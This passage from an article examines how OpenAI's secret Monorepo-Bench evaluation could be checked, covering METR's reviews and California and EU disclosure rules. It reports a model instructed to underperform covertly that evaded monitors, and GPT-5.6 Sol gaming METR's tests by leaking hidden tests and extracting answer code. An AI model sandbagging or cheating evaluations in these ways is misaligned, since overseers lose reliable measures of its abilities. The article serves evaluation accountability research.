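OpenAI has good reasons not to publish the tasks. Its training code contains methods that competitors would like to copy, and it may also help attackers find weak points in its systems. Pull requests are especially hard to release because the hidden tests have to run the surrounding software. To publish a four-line fix as a working task, OpenAI might have to publish thousands of lines of other code. Publication could also put the answers in the training data of later models.

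None of these reasons applies to the number of tasks, the margin of error or a human score. The case for keeping the threshold secret is stronger, because a model that knew the threshold could aim to score just below it. But OpenAI publishes thresholds for its biology tests, so it doesn't seem to regard this as a serious danger there.

The secrecy matters more because OpenAI has an interest in the result. High scores help it attract customers, investors and staff, and show progress towards the automated researcher it wants to build, while low scores help it avoid extra safeguards and awkward questions from governments. One commenter in the LessWrong thread suggested that OpenAI might advertise its most impressive results while having "an incentive to not boost these benchmarks too much". The commenter offered no evidence that it had done so.

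OpenAI probably had only a modest incentive to score low, since a High rating in self-improvement requires only tighter security. The incentive would be much stronger near the Critical threshold, where OpenAI would have to halt development.

Incentives can affect a score without anyone being dishonest. Engineers will look for a fault in the scaffold if a model scores surprisingly badly on a test that the company wants to advertise, but they may stop looking sooner if the low score is convenient. To its credit, OpenAI investigated and reported o3-mini's tool failures, but outsiders can't tell how hard it looked for similar problems in later models.

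The model may also be able to lower its own score on purpose. In the September experiment with 50 Monorepo-Bench tasks, OpenAI told Astra to underperform and avoid detection. A monitor that read Astra's private reasoning caught none of the cases where it underperformed, and one that saw the whole attempt caught 2.1%. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch the model doing this covertly. Astra underperformed because it was instructed to, but the result means that even someone with complete access to the tasks and code could not be sure that a low score reflected the model's ability.

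### What METR could check

Outside groups have tested OpenAI's models, but usually on the groups' own tasks. Before the release of GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, METR tried to estimate its time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. OpenAI gave METR both the finished model and a version without the usual guardrails, along with access to the model's raw reasoning and answers to questions about risk. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

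Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. On one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
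|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measure of Sol's ability. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting cheating attempts as failures may understate its ability. Counting them as successes also measures skill at cheating. Excluding them removes several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative about a strong model.

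METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold. It based this on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, so the conclusion is only partly independent of OpenAI's results. It also concerns the Critical threshold, not the High one, so it does not confirm the rating that Monorepo-Bench helped support for earlier models.

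Behaviour like Sol's could undermine any pull request evaluation, since they all rely on hidden tests. If a model finds a way to read those tests, its score is meaningless, and only someone who reads the rollouts would know. OpenAI's published accounts of Monorepo-Bench don't include a cheating rate.

METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR understood informally that these teams would check only for confidential information, and it did not change its conclusions or tone in response to their review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public facts. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

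Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff about Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) came closer to an audit of this evidence, drawing on the survey questions and other unpublished material. The key survey question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero.

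Anthropic had reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold. Five had at first given a different answer, and Anthropic followed up with them. METR (2026) found that one of the five never directly answered the question and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. Readers could not have discovered this from Anthropic's public summary, but METR was able to ask for details. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review but didn't.

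METR has also tried assessing whole companies, a plan it set out in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models and unpublished information about how they used them. The companies had no right to approve the final report, but they could redact their own information or leave the project without anyone being told. METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions, including how hard it resisted redactions. The report is about whether AI agents could escape human control inside the companies, so it doesn't check the scores on any company's pull request test.

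### What the law requires

All these reviews were voluntary. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an advocacy article about METR's report, calls on Congress to make outside evaluation mandatory. California and the European Union already require developers to disclose some information, but neither gives the public a right to see the tests.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It may redact trade secrets and information whose release would endanger security, but it must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law also forbids materially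 false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

SB 53 gives a developer a reason not to invent a score, and the records might help an investigator later. But the law does not require an outside audit, and it does not specify how many tasks a test must have or whether the developer must publish a human score. A chart with a short description would probably count as a summary.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks companies to disclose much more, but mostly in confidence. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed. For their most capable models, they must send the EU's AI Office a report that covers the tasks in each relevant evaluation, the scoring, the methods used to draw out the model's abilities, and any comparison with human scores. The report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs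 and outputs from each evaluation. Companies must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or they cannot find anyone qualified.

Those requirements cover much of what is missing from OpenAI's public account. The public gets at most a shortened version of the report, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI included Monorepo-Bench. Five samples would show what the tasks look like but are far too few to estimate how many are faulty. The AI Office could enforce the underlying law only from August 2026, a month after OpenAI dropped the test.

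### Ways to check more

An auditor working inside the company could answer many of the open questions without publishing any code. She could read a random sample of tasks, rerun some of the rollouts, and search the training data for the solutions. If she read 30 tasks and found none broken, she could be 95% confident that fewer than one in ten of all the tasks were broken. If she found nine broken, about the share that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Pro, the 95% range for the whole set would be 17% to 48%. If the broken tasks were impossible to pass, o3, which scored 44%, would then have solved between 53% and 85% of the sound ones. She would need a larger sample to tell whether o3 was close to an engineer's level.

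An audit of this kind could establish that a score was correct and that the tasks were fair, but not that a model that passes them is as useful as a research engineer. The audit would also be less valuable if the company could choose the sample, end the visit or block the findings.

Publishing retired tasks would let many more people look for faults. OpenAI could start with OPQA, where the number of unsolvable problems is still unknown, or with pull requests for code it no longer uses. Outsiders could rerun older models that are still available and collect human scores, which OpenAI never published. But they would learn little about the tests now in use, and if OpenAI chose which tasks to release, it might choose the best ones. OpenAI also may not be ready to retire Monorepo-Bench completely, since it was still using 50 of the tasks in September.

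Independent testers can also build tasks from other companies' private code, as Scale AI did with startups' code for part of SWE-bench Pro. The tester controls the tasks and can run every developer's models under the same limits, so the scores are comparable. However, code for billing or tax calculations is a poor substitute for code that trains AI models. A score on such tasks would show whether a model can work in an unfamiliar private codebase, but it could not confirm the model's score on tasks from OpenAI's code.

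Mowshowitz proposes that OpenAI, Anthropic and ideally Google each run every test that any of them runs. This would show whether a model does well only on its own maker's test, and a rival would have little reason to inflate the score. A reader of the article replied that the more organisations handle a test, the more likely it is to leak into training data. The proposal is also harder to apply to tests built from private code, because to run Claude on Monorepo-Bench through Anthropic's ordinary service, OpenAI would have to send pieces of its own code to Anthropic's servers.
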